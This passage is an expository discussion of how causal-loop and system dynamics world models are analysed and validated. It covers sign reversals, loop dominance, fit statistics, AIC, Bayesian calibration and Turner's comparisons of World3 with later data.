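In the example, output affects population directly, with a plus sign, and through pollution, with a minus sign. The direct route contributes +1 to A and the indirect route contributes −1 to A², so they cancel over two periods. They cancel because every link is given the same strength. If the modeller split pollution into air and water pollution, there would be two negative routes and the total would be −1, even though the world had not changed.

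Adding weights replaces the count with a sum of products, whose sign depends on how much harm the pollution does. Without them, the sign of the net effect is unknown, so its entry should be a question mark.

Software that simplifies large diagrams has to handle the same problem. Schoenberg and Eberlein (2020), in *Seamlessly Integrating Loops That Matter into Model Development and Analysis*, describe how the simulation program Stella merges several routes into one arrow. It adds up the strengths of the leading positive and negative routes over the whole run, as r and b, and calculates

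confidence = |r − |b|| / (r + |b|)

The result is 1 if all the influence has one sign and 0 if the positive and negative influences are equal. Below 0.99, the program colours the arrow grey instead of giving it a sign.

They also give an example of exact cancellation from an economic model by Nathaniel Mass, which has 494 loops. Expected price rises affect job vacancies through both the stock of goods and the backlog of orders. One route closes a balancing loop and the other a reinforcing loop. Each loop accounts for about 5 per cent of the model's behaviour, and their effects cancel at every moment. If one route had the wrong sign, the two effects would add instead.

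### Loop analysis and qualitative stability

In the 1970s the ecologist Richard Levins developed loop analysis to find out which net effects follow from signs alone. It applies to systems that settle at a new balance after a lasting push from outside, such as a permanent rise in output. Each variable also has some tendency to return to normal, as pollution does when it breaks down.

To find the effect of a push to X on Y, one lists every path from X to Y that visits no variable twice. For each path, one multiplies together the signs along it and a term for the feedback among the variables not on the path. If all the products have the same sign, the signs alone determine the direction of the effect. If they differ, the direction depends on the weights.

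For the example, this gives:

| Lasting push to ↓ | Population | Output | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Population** | + | + | + |
| **Output** | ? | + | + |
| **Pollution** | − | − | ? |

The effect of output on population has the sign of b × k − c × d, where b is the strength of the direct link, c and d are the strengths of the two links through pollution, and k is the rate at which pollution clears. With b = 0.3, c = 0.5, d = 0.4 and k = 1, the result is +0.1. If pollution clears half as fast, k = 0.5 and the result is 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05, so the effect becomes negative. Pollution accumulates more when it clears more slowly, so a modeller needs to know the clearing rate as well as the link strengths.

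The question mark for pollution's effect on itself is more surprising. Extra pollution lowers population, which lowers output, and lower output releases less pollution. If population and output reinforce each other strongly enough, a lasting outside source of pollution can reduce pollution in the end.

Reversing Q→N removes both question marks, and the other seven answers stay the same. Output then lowers population by both routes, and pollution's effect on itself becomes positive. The disputed sign therefore matters only for those two answers, provided the system settles under either version.

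A related question is whether the signs can guarantee that a system settles at all. The economists James Quirk and Richard Ruppert worked on this in 1965. For a system that changes continuously, three conditions together are enough:

- every variable tends to return to its normal level;
- no two variables reinforce each other, so any two-variable loop has one plus and one minus;
- no loop passes through three or more variables.

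Foxes and rabbits meet these conditions if each population also limits its own growth. The three-variable example violates two of them, because population and output reinforce each other and a loop runs through all three variables. It may still be stable, depending on the weights. Even a balancing loop can destabilize a system if it has three or more variables, because the correction may arrive after the original change has passed.

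The conditions do not apply to a pulse process, in which changes happen in discrete time steps. In such a process, any loop can make disturbances grow if its weights are large enough. A diagram must therefore have no loops for its signs alone to guarantee that a disturbance dies out, and world models have many loops.

### One period for every link

Roberts called the assumption that every link takes one period "a tremendous oversimplification." In his energy diagram, a dirtier environment drives people away much more slowly than new residents raise energy use.

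The assumption can change a forecast completely. Suppose the modeller decides that output raises population through food, and replaces Q→N with Q→food→N, both links plus. The new diagram makes the same causal claim in more detail, but both loops now have three links, so their effects on population, +1 and −1, arrive in the same period and cancel. After a unit rise in population, output rises in period 1, food and pollution rise in period 2, and no variable changes after that. In the original diagram, the disturbance grew by 32 per cent a period.

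A modeller can set each step to a fixed period, such as five years, and give slow links extra steps, so that a twenty-year effect passes through three intermediate variables. Roberts's alternative was to give each link its own delay. Either way, someone has to estimate the delays, and a wrong delay can be as serious as a wrong sign.

The pulse process also assumes that each link keeps its sign and strength at every level of the variables. If the weights vary with the level, the formula with powers of A no longer works, and the forecast must be computed one period at a time. Roberts and Brown added that no real variable grows without limit, because the system would change long before its values became very large. An eigenvalue above 1 therefore describes the first few periods after a disturbance and does not show where the system will be in 2100.

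### Which loop dominates, and when

In a full simulation, the strength of each link changes as the levels change, so different loops can drive the result at different times. An analyst can track this by recomputing the eigenvalues during the run. Goncalves explains in *Eigenvalue and Eigenvector Analysis of Dynamic Systems* that the analyst replaces the model's equations at each moment with a straight-line approximation, whose coefficients form a weighted matrix. In a continuous model, a disturbance grows if an eigenvalue has a real part above 0, rather than a size above 1.

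The next step is to calculate each link's elasticity, which is the percentage change in the dominant eigenvalue when the link becomes 1 per cent stronger. In the three-variable example with plain signs, the elasticities are 0.41 for N→Q, 0.23 for Q→N, and 0.18 each for Q→P and P→N. N→Q has the largest elasticity because it lies on both loops, so an error in its strength would distort a long-run forecast the most.

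Goncalves cautions that this concerns the eventual behaviour. Soon after a link changes, most of the effect comes from the eigenvectors, which determine how strongly each pattern of growth or decay appears in each variable. The approximation also requires smooth equations, and some analysts have had to alter their models for this reason, which changed the simulated results.

Loops That Matter avoids the approximation by using the numbers that the simulation produces. *Understanding model behavior using loops that matter* (Schoenberg, Davidsen and Eberlein, 2019) starts from the link score, a cause's signed share of the change in its effect, which Schoenberg's neural-network method also uses. Multiplying the link scores around a loop gives its loop score, and dividing that by the sum of the absolute values of all the loop scores gives the loop's share. If three loops score +3, −2 and −1, their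 shares are +50, −33 and −17 per cent. A loop, or a group of loops, dominates when its share reaches half.

One of their examples is a model of yeast in a closed vessel, in which the yeast multiplies, produces alcohol and is then killed by it. Like World3's standard run, it overshoots and collapses. Four loops drive it:

| Time | Dominant loop | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 0–51.5 | More yeast, more new cells | Reinforcing |
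| 52–66 | Alcohol slows the growth of new cells | Balancing |
| 66.5–75 | Alcohol kills cells | Balancing |
| 75.5–100 | Cells die naturally | Balancing |

The diagram includes all four loops from the start but doesn't show this order. Someone who fitted a matrix to the first fifty periods would see mostly the reinforcing loop and forecast continued growth.

The analysis also revealed a sign error in the equations. The number of new cells is proportional to 1.1 − 0.1 × alcohol, which becomes negative when alcohol passes 11. More yeast then means fewer "births", so the link changes from plus to minus and the reinforcing loop becomes a second cause of death. Researchers had used this model for years, and Schoenberg and his co-authors kept the flaw so that they could compare their results with earlier ones.

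Their original scores depended on whether the modeller drew the flows into and out of a stock separately or combined them, a flaw that *Improving Loops that Matter*, by Schoenberg, Hayward and Eberlein, later corrected. In one case, the outflow scored 1 when separate and 0.25 when combined, although the two models were mathematically identical. The yeast model has separate flows, so the exact dates in the table may depend on the old formula. The order of the phases is more reliable, because an eigenvalue analysis of the same model agreed on three phases and differed only in also crediting natural deaths between 66.5 and 75.

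The method gives every loop a score of zero when a system is at rest. If births exactly equal deaths, for example, two strong loops are holding the population steady, but both score zero.

World3 has far too many loops to examine by hand. Eberlein and Schoenberg (2020), in *Finding the Loops that Matter*, counted 330,574 in its 2004 version. Their search program found 2,709 of them, of which 112 each accounted for at least 0.1 per cent of the model's behaviour. Different loops were important at different stages of the run. In Mass's model, the program missed two of the 40 most important loops, both of which closely resembled loops it found.

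A common shortcut is to analyse only a small set of short loops that together include every link. Eberlein and Schoenberg show how this can mislead with an arms race between three countries:

- A wants as many weapons as B, and 90 per cent as many as C;
- B wants as many as A, and 110 per cent as many as C;
- C wants 110 per cent as many as A, and 90 per cent as many as B.

The loop between any two countries multiplies a change by at most 1, so the short loops alone suggest that the race will not escalate. But the loop from A to C to B and back multiplies it by 1.1 × 1.1 × 1 = 1.21, and in the simulation the long loops dominate by about time 50. *Analysing the validity and robustness of the iconic World 3 global model* (Jochaud Du Plessix, Fenet and Longaretti, 2021) studied World3 using a set of the smallest loops, so it may miss growth that comes from longer ones.

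### Reversing and deleting doubtful links

These methods show which links matter most if the signs are right. To find out how much a forecast depends on the signs, a modeller can change them and run the model again:

1. Write down the conclusions before testing anything, in a form that a run can contradict, such as "population peaks before 2100".
2. List the doubtful links, including any whose sign rests only on a correlation.
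3. For each doubtful link, run the model once with the sign reversed and once with the link deleted.
4. Run combinations of these changes.
5. Keep the conclusions that hold in every run. For each of the others, name the link that it depends on.

The next table does this for all four links in the three-variable example and shows where the variables settle after a single push of one unit. Every weight has a magnitude of 0.5 so that disturbances die out.

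| Version | Output after a push to population | Pollution after a push to population | Population after a push to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| As drawn | +0.57 | +0.29 | +0.29 |
| N→Q reversed | −0.44 | −0.22 | +0.22 |
| N→Q deleted | 0 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Q→N reversed | +0.36 | +0.18 | −0.55 |
| Q→N deleted | +0.44 | +0.22 | −0.22 |
| Q→P reversed | +0.80 | −0.40 | +1.20 |
| Q→P deleted | +0.67 | 0 | +0.67 |
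| P→N reversed | +0.80 | +0.40 | +1.20 |
| P→N deleted | +0.67 | +0.33 | +0.67 |

Few people would dispute that more workers produce more or that production pollutes. If Q→N is the only doubtful link, a rise in population still leaves both output and pollution higher. The forecast should not include the conclusion that a rise in output leaves population higher, because that conclusion fails whether the modeller reverses the sign of Q→N or deletes the link.

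Testing links one at a time can give false reassurance. Roberts and Brown found that reversing any single sign in their energy diagram would not keep its values within bounds, but that reversing any of three different pairs would. One pair combined the new tariff with factories leaving the area whenever a power station opened, which they doubted was feasible. A modeller who reversed one sign at a time would have concluded that unlimited growth did not depend on any doubtful link. Ten doubtful links give 1,024 versions of the matrix if each link can be kept or reversed, and 59,049 if each can also be deleted. A modeller can test every version of a small matrix, but for a large simulation may have to settle for all the pairs and a random sample of the rest. The weights also need to be varied, since a conclusion may hold under every change of sign with one set of weights and fail with another.

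In a full simulation, a link is usually a curve, and reversing it may imply something absurd, such as pollution preventing deaths. Substituting a curve that a critic would defend is more useful. For World2, this could be a table in which the birth rate keeps falling at high living standards. If the model still collapses with the new table, the collapse does not depend on how Forrester modelled births in rich societies.

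## Testing a model meant for long-range forecasts

Reversing doubtful links shows which conclusions depend on them. To check whether the links are right, a reviewer has to compare the model with something outside it, such as known mechanisms or later events. Jay Forrester and Peter Senge listed 17 tests for this purpose in 1980. Balderstone's *Increasing User Confidence in System Dynamics Models* counts five tests of a model's structure, eight of its behaviour and four of the policies people draw from it.

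Zagonel and Corbet report in *Levels of Confidence in System Dynamics Modeling* that Richardson worried the list of tests was so daunting that many modellers used none of it. The engineer Yaman Barlas made the list more manageable by putting the tests in order. His *Model Validation in System Dynamics* (1994) tells reviewers to check each equation against what people know, then run the model under unusual conditions, and only then compare it with history. A model that contradicts a known cause fails, however well it fits the data. Barlas developed the scheme in *Formal aspects of model validity and validation in system dynamics* (1996). By then he had found only three articles on validity in ten years of the field's main journal.

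### Checking each link and equation

Balderstone wants people who know the real system, but not the modelling method, to go through a diagram link by link. He gives them eight standard objections, borrowed from a management method called the Theory of Constraints. One is that cause and effect are the wrong way round. Another is that the link, if real, would have another effect that nobody has observed. For example, if pollution lowers population by making people ill, polluted districts should have more lung disease. None of the eight covers a plus that should be a minus, so reviewers of a signed diagram have to check for that too.

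The next test is whether the units balance. Births per year must equal people multiplied by a rate per year, without an invented constant to make the units match. This test catches an equation that adds yearly emissions directly to a stock of pollution, but it can't catch a wrong sign, because a quantity has the same units whether the modeller adds or subtracts it. Any version of World2's disputed birth table would also pass, whether births rise or fall with living standards, because the table's multipliers have no units.

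Putting extreme values into a single equation is a better way to find wrong signs. Trying a very high alcohol level in the yeast model's equation for new cells would have exposed its sign error at once. The test would also catch a negative sign on the link from output to population, because the model would then predict more people in a world that produces nothing than in one that produces food.

The test works only where the reviewer knows the answer. Everyone knows what happens to people without food, but in 1971 hardly anyone had lived at five times the average living standard. World2's error in births is at the high-living-standard end of the table.

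A reviewer should also check whether the model leaves out an important variable by adding it and running the model again. If adding a separate stock of schooling turned World2's collapse into a smooth levelling off, the original boundary would be too narrow. The reverse test is to remove a variable and see whether the behaviour changes. Mass and Senge, in *Alternative Tests for the Selection of Model Variables*, prefer this to a significance test on one equation. However, it shows only that the variable affects the model's behaviour, and a link with the wrong sign can have a large effect too.

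Zagonel and Corbet describe a 2005 study by Wakeland and Hoarfrost that compared the costs and benefits of the tests. Wakeland and Hoarfrost rated checks of structure, units and boundary above the more popular sensitivity analysis, but admitted that their measures were partly subjective and that the results could vary between models.

### Running the model under unusual conditions

In *Tests of Model Behavior That Can Detect Structural Flaws*, Barlas tested his own advice by simulating an epidemic in a growing population and treating the simulation as the real world. The waves of illness were about 32 months apart. He then built three flawed models of the epidemic, and all three reproduced the simulated record well enough to pass the usual comparisons.

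The second model had the most serious flaw. In the true system, people lose their immunity after a time and can fall ill again, which causes the waves. The flawed model made immunity permanent, and Barlas adjusted its population growth until new births supplied enough people to produce similar waves. Three changes exposed it:

| Change | True system | Flawed model |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody recovers | Sharp rise in illness, then steady decline | Waves on a rising trend |
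| Fertility halved | Similar waves, slower growth | Waves 60 months apart instead of 35 |
| No births or deaths | Waves around a constant level | A single rise and fall |

The first model was harder to fault. It replaced the reinforcing loops of population growth with a constant inflow of about 23 people a month, yet it responded correctly to changes in its parameters and failed clearly only when nobody recovered. In the true system, births then collapse because people with visible illness have no children, but the model's inflow stayed constant.

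None of the three models has a reversed sign, but the same method should expose a reversed sign that changes which loop drives the behaviour. The test is harder in practice than in the experiment, because Barlas could run the true system under any condition he liked, while a world modeller usually has to guess how the real world would respond. Sometimes a real country can be used for comparison. When World2's tables were compared with the rich, uncrowded United States of 1970, the births came out far too high.

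Barlas and Kanar, in *Structure-oriented Behavior Tests in Model Validation*, wrote a program to run hundreds of such tests. The modeller states what should happen under a given condition, such as food consumption declining to zero after births stop. The program runs the model and classifies the resulting curve by its shape. This saves time and prevents modellers from seeing the shape they hope for in a noisy curve, but the expected shape still comes from the modeller. If the modeller wrongly believes that richer people have more children, the link in the model and the expected result will share the mistake.

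Schoenberg and Swartz suggest a newer test where modelers calculate which loops dominate at each stage and ask experts whether the result is plausible. They would reject an epidemic model in which a loop unrelated to infection drives the early spread. They acknowledge that the calculation doesn't show whether a dominant loop is real, but it directs the experts to the few links that matter most.

### Splitting the error into three parts

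The next test is fit to history. In *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models*, Sterman (1983) called it weak but necessary. He objected to the usual practice of plotting the simulated and actual curves together and asking readers whether they looked close enough.

He recommended the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average of the squared gaps between simulated values S and actual values A. The econometrician Henri Theil had shown how to split it:

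MSE = (S̄ − Ā)² + (s_S − s_A)² + 2(1 − r) s_S s_A

Here S̄ and Ā are the averages of the two series, s_S and s_A are their standard deviations, and r is their correlation. The first term is bias, the second is unequal variation, and the third is imperfect co-movement. In this invented example, the figures are a population in millions:

| Year | Actual | Simulated | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
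| 1 | 13 | 8 | 25 |
| 2 | 19 | 24 | 25 |
| 3 | 21 | 20 | 1 |
| 4 | 27 | 36 | 81 |

The MSE is 132/4 = 33. The averages are 22 and 20, so bias contributes 2² = 4. The standard deviations are 10 and 5, so unequal variation contributes 5² = 25. The correlation is 0.96, so imperfect co-movement contributes 2 × 0.04 × 10 × 5 = 4. About three-quarters of the error comes from unequal variation, because the simulated population grows by 28 million and the real one by 14 million. This is the worst kind of error in a long forecast because the gap widens every year.

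Sterman applied the split to a model of energy and the American economy that runs from 1950 to 2050. Simulated investment had a typical error of 11.7 per cent, and nearly 90 per cent of the mean squared error (MSE) came from imperfect co-movement with actual investment. There is good reason to ignore this error, because actual investment fluctuated with the business cycle, which the model leaves out on purpose.

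Sterman's defence of the errors in energy use is less convincing. The typical error was 9.7 per cent, and nearly two-thirds of the mean squared error came from unequal variation between the simulated and actual series. The model assumed that 80 per cent of primary energy always reached users, while the real share fell from 88 per cent in 1950 to 70 per cent in 1977. Simulated energy use therefore grew too fast. Sterman argued that this did not matter for comparing policies, but it would matter to anyone who used the curve as a forecast for 2050.

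### Why a high R² proves little

R², the share of variation explained, is often calculated as the squared correlation. In the example above it is 0.96² = 0.92, although the simulated population grows twice as fast as the real one. Correlation doesn't measure bias or differences in scale, so any two series that rise in nearly straight lines will have an R² close to 1.

Another version of R² is 1 − MSE / (variance of the actual series). In the example it is 1 − 33/25 = −0.32, which correctly shows a bad fit. But this version compares the model with a forecast of the period's average for every year, which works poorly for anything that grows. World population rose from about 3 billion in 1960 to 7.8 billion in 2020. A model that was wrong by 200 million people every year, or about two and a half years' growth, would still have an R² of about 0.98.

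A good fit is weak evidence that a model's signs are right. World2 and the rival model with Nordhaus's sign agree as long as living standards and crowding rise together, so they would get the same R² and the same error split. Sterman quotes the economist Phelps Brown's warning that "it is fatally easy to get a good fit" with series that move together.

### Forecasting years the model has not seen

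In a holdout test, the modeller fits the model to the early part of the record, runs it over the rest and measures the error. Larson (1983), in *Summary statistics and forecasting performance*, showed by example that the model with better summary statistics does not always forecast better.

Only data that did not exist when the modeller finished are certain not to have influenced the model. Sterman argued that system dynamicists can treat the whole historical record as a holdout, because they set their parameters from interviews, engineering data and other detailed studies instead of fitting them to the aggregate series. But modellers know roughly what happened, and most would revise a model in which world population shrank in the 1960s.

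Test data can distinguish two models with opposite signs only if it includes cases where their forecasts differ. For World2 and its rival, a few years of data from a country that became richer without becoming more crowded would be more useful than decades in which wealth and crowding rose together.

A model can do well on a single holdout period by luck, so a rolling test repeats the forecast from successive starting years. With fifty years of data and at least thirty for fitting, a modeller can make ten-year forecasts from each of years 30 to 40. These eleven forecasts overlap heavily and cover only two separate decades. Even one test of a ninety-year forecast from a model fitted to fifty years of data would require 140 years of data.

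A model's forecast errors should be compared with those of a simple baseline. The simplest is a random walk, whose best forecast is no change. This is too easy to beat when a series is growing, so a fairer baseline adds the average past change, or drift. World population was about 5.32 billion in 1990, 6.15 billion in 2000 and 6.99 billion in 2010. A forecast of no change made in 2000 would have missed the 2010 figure by 0.84 billion, while adding the previous decade's increase would have missed it by only about 0.01 billion. A complicated model that missed by 0.3 billion would beat the first baseline but do much worse than the second.

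The baseline also shows how wide a long forecast's range should be. A 95 per cent prediction interval should contain the true value 19 times out of 20, and a rolling test can check whether it does. Suppose yearly changes vary independently around a steady drift with a standard deviation of σ, and the modeller estimates the drift from T changes. The forecast error after h years then has a standard deviation of

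σ × √(h + h²/T)

With T = 50, the forecast's standard error is 3.5σ after ten years and 15.9σ after ninety. At ninety years, most of the variance comes from not knowing the drift exactly, and the 95% interval extends about 31σ either side of the forecast. That interval assumes the drift never changes, but world modellers mostly want to know whether it will.

### The Akaike criterion

When two models fit the same data, the one with more adjustable coefficients has an unfair advantage. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), named after the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, corrects for this:

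AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of estimated coefficients, and L is the likelihood, which is how probable the model makes the observed data when its coefficients have their best values. Lower scores are better. An extra coefficient costs 2 points, so it must raise ln L by more than 1 to be worth including. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the criterion becomes, apart from a constant,

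AIC = n ln(MSE) + 2k

where n is the number of observations.

Two models' scores are comparable only if the models describe the same observations in the same units. Measuring population in millions instead of billions multiplies the MSE by a million. With fifty observations, that adds 50 × ln(1,000,000) ≈ 691 points to the score, even though the forecasts are the same.

### Six futures for one world

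Pasdirtz's component models show how far the criterion can mislead. *World-System (1960-2100) Six Futures for the World System*, a post from February 2025, applies versions of one model to a single history of the world. The versions differ only in their outside drivers. One has none, while others assume that the United States, Russia or China leads the world system. Their forecasts for 2100 range from steady growth to collapse.

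| Model | AIC | Future described in the post |
|---|---|---|
| World, no leader | −3.91 | Growth then collapse in one passage, steady growth in another |
| United States | 109.57 | Growth then collapse |
| Russia | 117.95 | Exponential growth or unstable cycles, depending on the version |
| China | 136.50 | "Stable growth" in one passage, "collapse" in another |

The post names the first model as the best. Taken literally, a gap of 113.48 points makes the American model e^(−113.48/2) times as likely as the first to be the better one, or about 1 in 4 × 10²⁴. Fifty years of data could hardly justify such confidence.

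The scores cannot be comparable if the models differ only in their outside drivers. The model with no leader is then the American model with the driver's coefficients set to zero, so adding the driver can't make the best fit worse. It can raise the AIC by at most 2 points per extra coefficient. If three American components each acted on all three world components, the nine extra coefficients could add at most 18 points. A gap of 113 would need at least 57 extra coefficients. Perhaps the models cover different years, or the program stopped before it found the best fit. The post also plots a random walk as a baseline but gives no score for it.

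Even comparable AIC scores would be almost useless for judging forecasts for 2100. The AIC measures how well a model predicts data like the data it was fitted to, usually one step ahead. Suppose one model multiplies a disturbance by 1.01 every year and another by 0.99. Their forecasts for next year differ by 2 per cent of the disturbance, which noise in the data could easily hide. After ninety years, the disturbance has grown to 2.4 times its original size in the first model and shrunk to 0.4 times in the second.

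The drivers cause a further problem. During the fitting years, the American model can use what happened in America, but from then to 2100 it needs a forecast of America, which the AIC doesn't score. The post says that the results follow directly from the behaviour of the leading country's model.

The post also gives an average growth rate of −11.5 per cent a year for the world's growth component and attributes it mainly to a crisis around the 1980s. The component averages zero because it comes from standardised series, so if it rises throughout, it must cross zero near the middle of the period. Percentage changes become enormous when the starting value is close to zero, so the figure would look alarming even if growth were perfectly smooth.

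### Bayesian estimation and calibration

Bayesian methods estimate a probability distribution for each coefficient instead of a single best value. The modeller combines a prior, which describes what values are plausible before seeing the data, with the likelihood to get a posterior. Under the posterior, a link might have a 90 per cent chance of being positive, and the modeller can carry that uncertainty into the forecast. Peterson had already asked in 1976 how far one could trust a model's forecasts.

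The likelihood of a system dynamics model is often hard to calculate, because random disturbances affect the model at every step and the calculation must average over every path they could have taken. Rahmandad, Akhavan and Jalali (2025), in *Incorporating Deep Learning Into System Dynamics*, avoid this calculation by running the model many times with different parameters and training a neural network to infer the parameters from each simulated history. The trained network gives a posterior for new data almost immediately. The paper tests the method on a random walk and an epidemic model.

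*Benchmarking Estimation of Dynamic Models in Social and Behavioral Sciences* reports that the approach works well across a range of models given enough training data, but has trouble estimating the size of the random disturbances. This is a serious weakness for long forecasts because their prediction intervals depend on that size. Li, Rahmandad and Sterman (2025), in *Beyond Least Squares*, compare simpler methods on an epidemic model and say the field does little formal estimation because of incomplete data, wrong equations, random disturbances and measurement error.

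Simulation-based calibration checks whether such a method gives honest probabilities. *Learning Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) applies it to a type of state-space model in these steps:

1. Draw a set of parameters from the prior.
2. Simulate a data set with them.
3. Fit the model to the simulated data and draw samples from the posterior.
4. Find the rank of the true parameter among the samples.
5. Repeat many times and plot the ranks.

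If the method works, the true value is equally likely to take any rank among the samples. If it is too often above or below nearly all of them, the posteriors are too narrow. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) states the same condition for ranges, which is that 90 per cent intervals should contain the true value 90 per cent of the time. The condition also applies to signs, so when the method gives links a 90 per cent chance of being positive, about nine in ten of those links should be positive across the simulated cases.

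Passing this check does not show that the real link is positive. The model generates the test data, so if its equations force a link to be positive when the real one is negative, the simulated data will contain the same mistake and the ranks will show no problem. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) points out that passing does not even guarantee a correct posterior. For example, a method that ignored the data and always returned the prior would pass.

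The same paper tests what happens when the simulator differs from the system it represents. In one artificial task, a network trained only on simulations was poorly calibrated, while other methods that also used 1,000 examples with known parameters did much better. No such examples exist for the world, because its true parameters are unknown.

A modeller can instead add a term for the model's own error:

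observation = simulation + model error + measurement error

*Batch Sequential Experimental Design for Calibration of Stochastic Simulation Models* (2025) notes that the data may not be enough to distinguish the effects of a model's error from those of its parameters. If births fall faster than World2 predicts, the explanation could be a wrong birth table or an error term that lowered births over that period. Both explanations fit the past equally well, but they give different population forecasts for 2100.

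### Usefulness or prediction

Many system dynamicists would say that most of this section sets the wrong standard. Forrester held that a modeller should judge a model by whether it suits its purpose, and Sterman added that no single, absolute or objective test of validity can exist. Barlas places models on a scale of usefulness instead of sorting them into true and false. In this view, a world model is useful if it helps people see that growth in a finite world will meet limits, even if every date on its graphs is wrong.

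Barlas also has a good technical objection to significance tests. They usually assume that the model and reality are the same, then look for evidence against this. Finding none is weak support for the model, especially when data are scarce, because a world model tested on six data points would pass more easily than one tested on six hundred. Sommer (1981), in *Some Controversies on Predictive and Non-Predictive Validation Strategies for Dynamic, Socio-Economic Models*, accepted that such tests could not settle a model's validity, but argued that modellers should still use the information as one step among several.

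Zagonel and Corbet treat forecasting as a separate kind of modelling with its own tests. They also note that the later list of 12 tests in Sterman's textbook omits the tests of prediction that Forrester and Senge had included. The omission is reasonable for a model that a company uses to explore its hiring policy. It is harder to excuse for world models, because people use them to decide whether to restrain economic growth, and the case for restraint depends on a forecast of what will happen without it. Allen (1975), in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, concluded for the RAND Corporation that Forrester and Meadows had overstated how suitable their model was as a policy tool.

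The stronger objection is that "usefulness" can protect a model from any evidence against it. If the curves match later data, its supporters count that in its favour, and if they don't, the model was never a forecast. Lane does something close to this when he denies that the world models were forecasts but includes, among the signs of their growing acceptance, Graham Turner's claim that *The Limits to Growth* "checks out with reality". A comparison can support a model only if it could also have counted against it. Lane himself warns against holding core assumptions so deeply that nobody can refute them, or even remembers making them.

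Modellers can make a long-range model testable without promising exact dates by saying in advance which patterns it rules out. World2's tables, for example, rule out very low birth rates in rich, uncrowded countries, so the American figures for 1970 count against them, whatever Forrester's purpose was.

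## How world models have fared against later data

World3 has the longest record of any world model, because Meadows and colleagues published its runs in 1972. The best-known run, the standard run, assumes that the habits of 1900 to 1970 continue. *Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (Turner, 2014) describes how it ends. Extracting non-renewable resources takes 5 per cent of industrial capital until half the resources are gone. The share then climbs steeply, reaching 50 per cent when 30 per cent of the resources remain, and industry can no longer replace its worn-out machines. Industrial output per person falls from about 2015, followed by food and health services. Death rates rise from about 2020, and from about 2030 the population shrinks by half a billion a decade.

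*The Limits to Growth* did not predict collapse before 2000, although critics have often said it did. Every run it printed still showed growth in that year, so data up to 2000 could test World3's account of growth but not its account of collapse.

### Turner's comparison for 1970 to 2000

*A comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 years of reality* (Turner, 2008) was the first full test of three runs against data for the eight variables on the 1972 graphs. The "comprehensive technology" run adds recycling, pollution control and higher crop yields, and the "stabilised world" run also adds smaller families and limits on material consumption. The table gives the percentage by which each run was above or below the data in 2000.

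| Variable (proxy) | Standard run | Comprehensive technology | Stabilised world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0 | 0 | −25 |
| Birth rate | +15 | +5 | −30 |
| Death rate | +40 | −10 | 0 |
| Food per person (calories) | −5 | +100 | +25 |
| Industrial output per person (UN index) | +5 | +35 | +10 |
| Services per person (literacy, electricity) | −5 to +30 | +35 to +80 | +45 to +90 |
| Resources left (energy) | −25 to −5 | 0 to +30 | −10 to +20 |
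| Pollution (carbon dioxide) | +15 | −55 | −55 |

Turner treated gaps of up to 20 per cent as within the uncertainty of the data. Over the whole period, the standard run's typical error was below 20 per cent of the average for every variable except the death rate.

World3 projected population well. It did better than two simple extrapolations because it slowed population growth by about the right amount. Adding the increase of the 1960s, about 0.7 billion, in each later decade gives 5.8 billion people in 2000, which is 6 per cent too few. Continuing the 1970 growth rate of 2.1 per cent gives 6.9 billion, which is 12 per cent too many. Birth rates fell as the world grew richer, both in the model run and in reality, which agrees with the minus sign that World3 gives the slow effect of income on family size.

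However, the population was right partly because two errors cancelled. Real rates in 2000 were roughly 22 births and 9 deaths per thousand people. World3's rates were 15 and 40 per cent too high, at about 25 and 13, which still gives growth close to 1.3 per cent. Turner argues that a serious flaw in one part of World3 would spread to other parts and produce several mismatches with the data. The birth and death rates are a counterexample, since their errors were sizeable but did not show up in the population total.

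The pollution result depends on an arbitrary choice of baseline. World3 assumes no pollution in 1900, so Turner subtracted 300 parts per million, roughly that year's concentration, from the carbon dioxide figures. The concentration rose from about 326 to 370 between 1970 and 2000, so the excess grew 2.7 times, close to the run's threefold increase. Subtracting the pre-industrial level of 280 would give a twofold increase and make the run nearly 60 per cent too high.

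### Links that had not yet acted

Thirty years of agreement with the data is good evidence for the reinforcing loops that drive growth, in which capital produces more capital and people have children, but almost none for the links that cause the collapse, because those had barely begun to take effect.

In the standard run, about 70 per cent of the resources remained in 2000, so extraction still took 5 per cent of capital. If a modeller had removed the link that makes extraction take more capital as resources run down, or reversed it so that extraction took less, the run would have matched the data up to 2000 exactly as well.

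When this link begins to matter depends on how much there is to extract. Turner treated energy as the scarce resource and estimated the original stock at between 60,000 and 150,000 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). In 2000, 76 per cent of the smaller stock remained, or 91 per cent of the larger. At 500 exajoules a year, roughly the present use of fossil fuels, half the smaller stock would be gone by about 2031 and half the larger by about 2123.

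The link from pollution to deaths had nearly as little effect. In World3, pollution at two or three times the 1970 level shortens lives by about 0.2 per cent, and it takes 40 times the 1970 level to shorten them by 10 per cent. With the wrong sign, the link would have lengthened lives by about 0.2 per cent, too little to notice beside a 40 per cent error in the death rate.

Turner accepted part of this. He wrote that full confirmation of the collapse would require either the collapse itself or enough confidence beforehand in World3's thresholds and damage curves. He still thought the match gave "considerable but not complete confirmation". The match gave very little confirmation of the downward half of the curve.

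In his 2014 update, Turner added data to 2010 and again found that the standard run fit best. His industrial output data ended in 2007, eight years before output begins to fall in that run. He saw the slowing growth in output as consistent with an approaching peak, and asked whether the 2008 financial crisis was an early sign of collapse. Growth would also slow if output were levelling off.

### The sensitivity studies of the 1970s

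Critics tested World3 long before later data were available for comparison. Turner recounts that Vermeulen and de Jongh in 1976, and de Jongh in 1978, changed three parameters of its industrial sector by 10 per cent from 1970 onwards. The results changed greatly, and the critics concluded that such small changes could prevent the collapse.

Modest changes can have this effect because growth in capital is a small difference between two larger numbers:

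growth rate = (share of output invested ÷ capital needed per unit of yearly output) − 1 ÷ lifetime of capital

Suppose that firms invest 36 per cent of output, that each unit of yearly output needs 3 units of capital, and that capital lasts 14 years. Capital grows by 0.36/3 − 1/14, or 4.9 per cent a year. If each of the three numbers is 10 per cent less favourable, growth falls to 0.324/3.3 − 1/12.6, or 1.9 per cent. With population growing at about 2 per cent, output per person would stop rising, although no link has changed sign.

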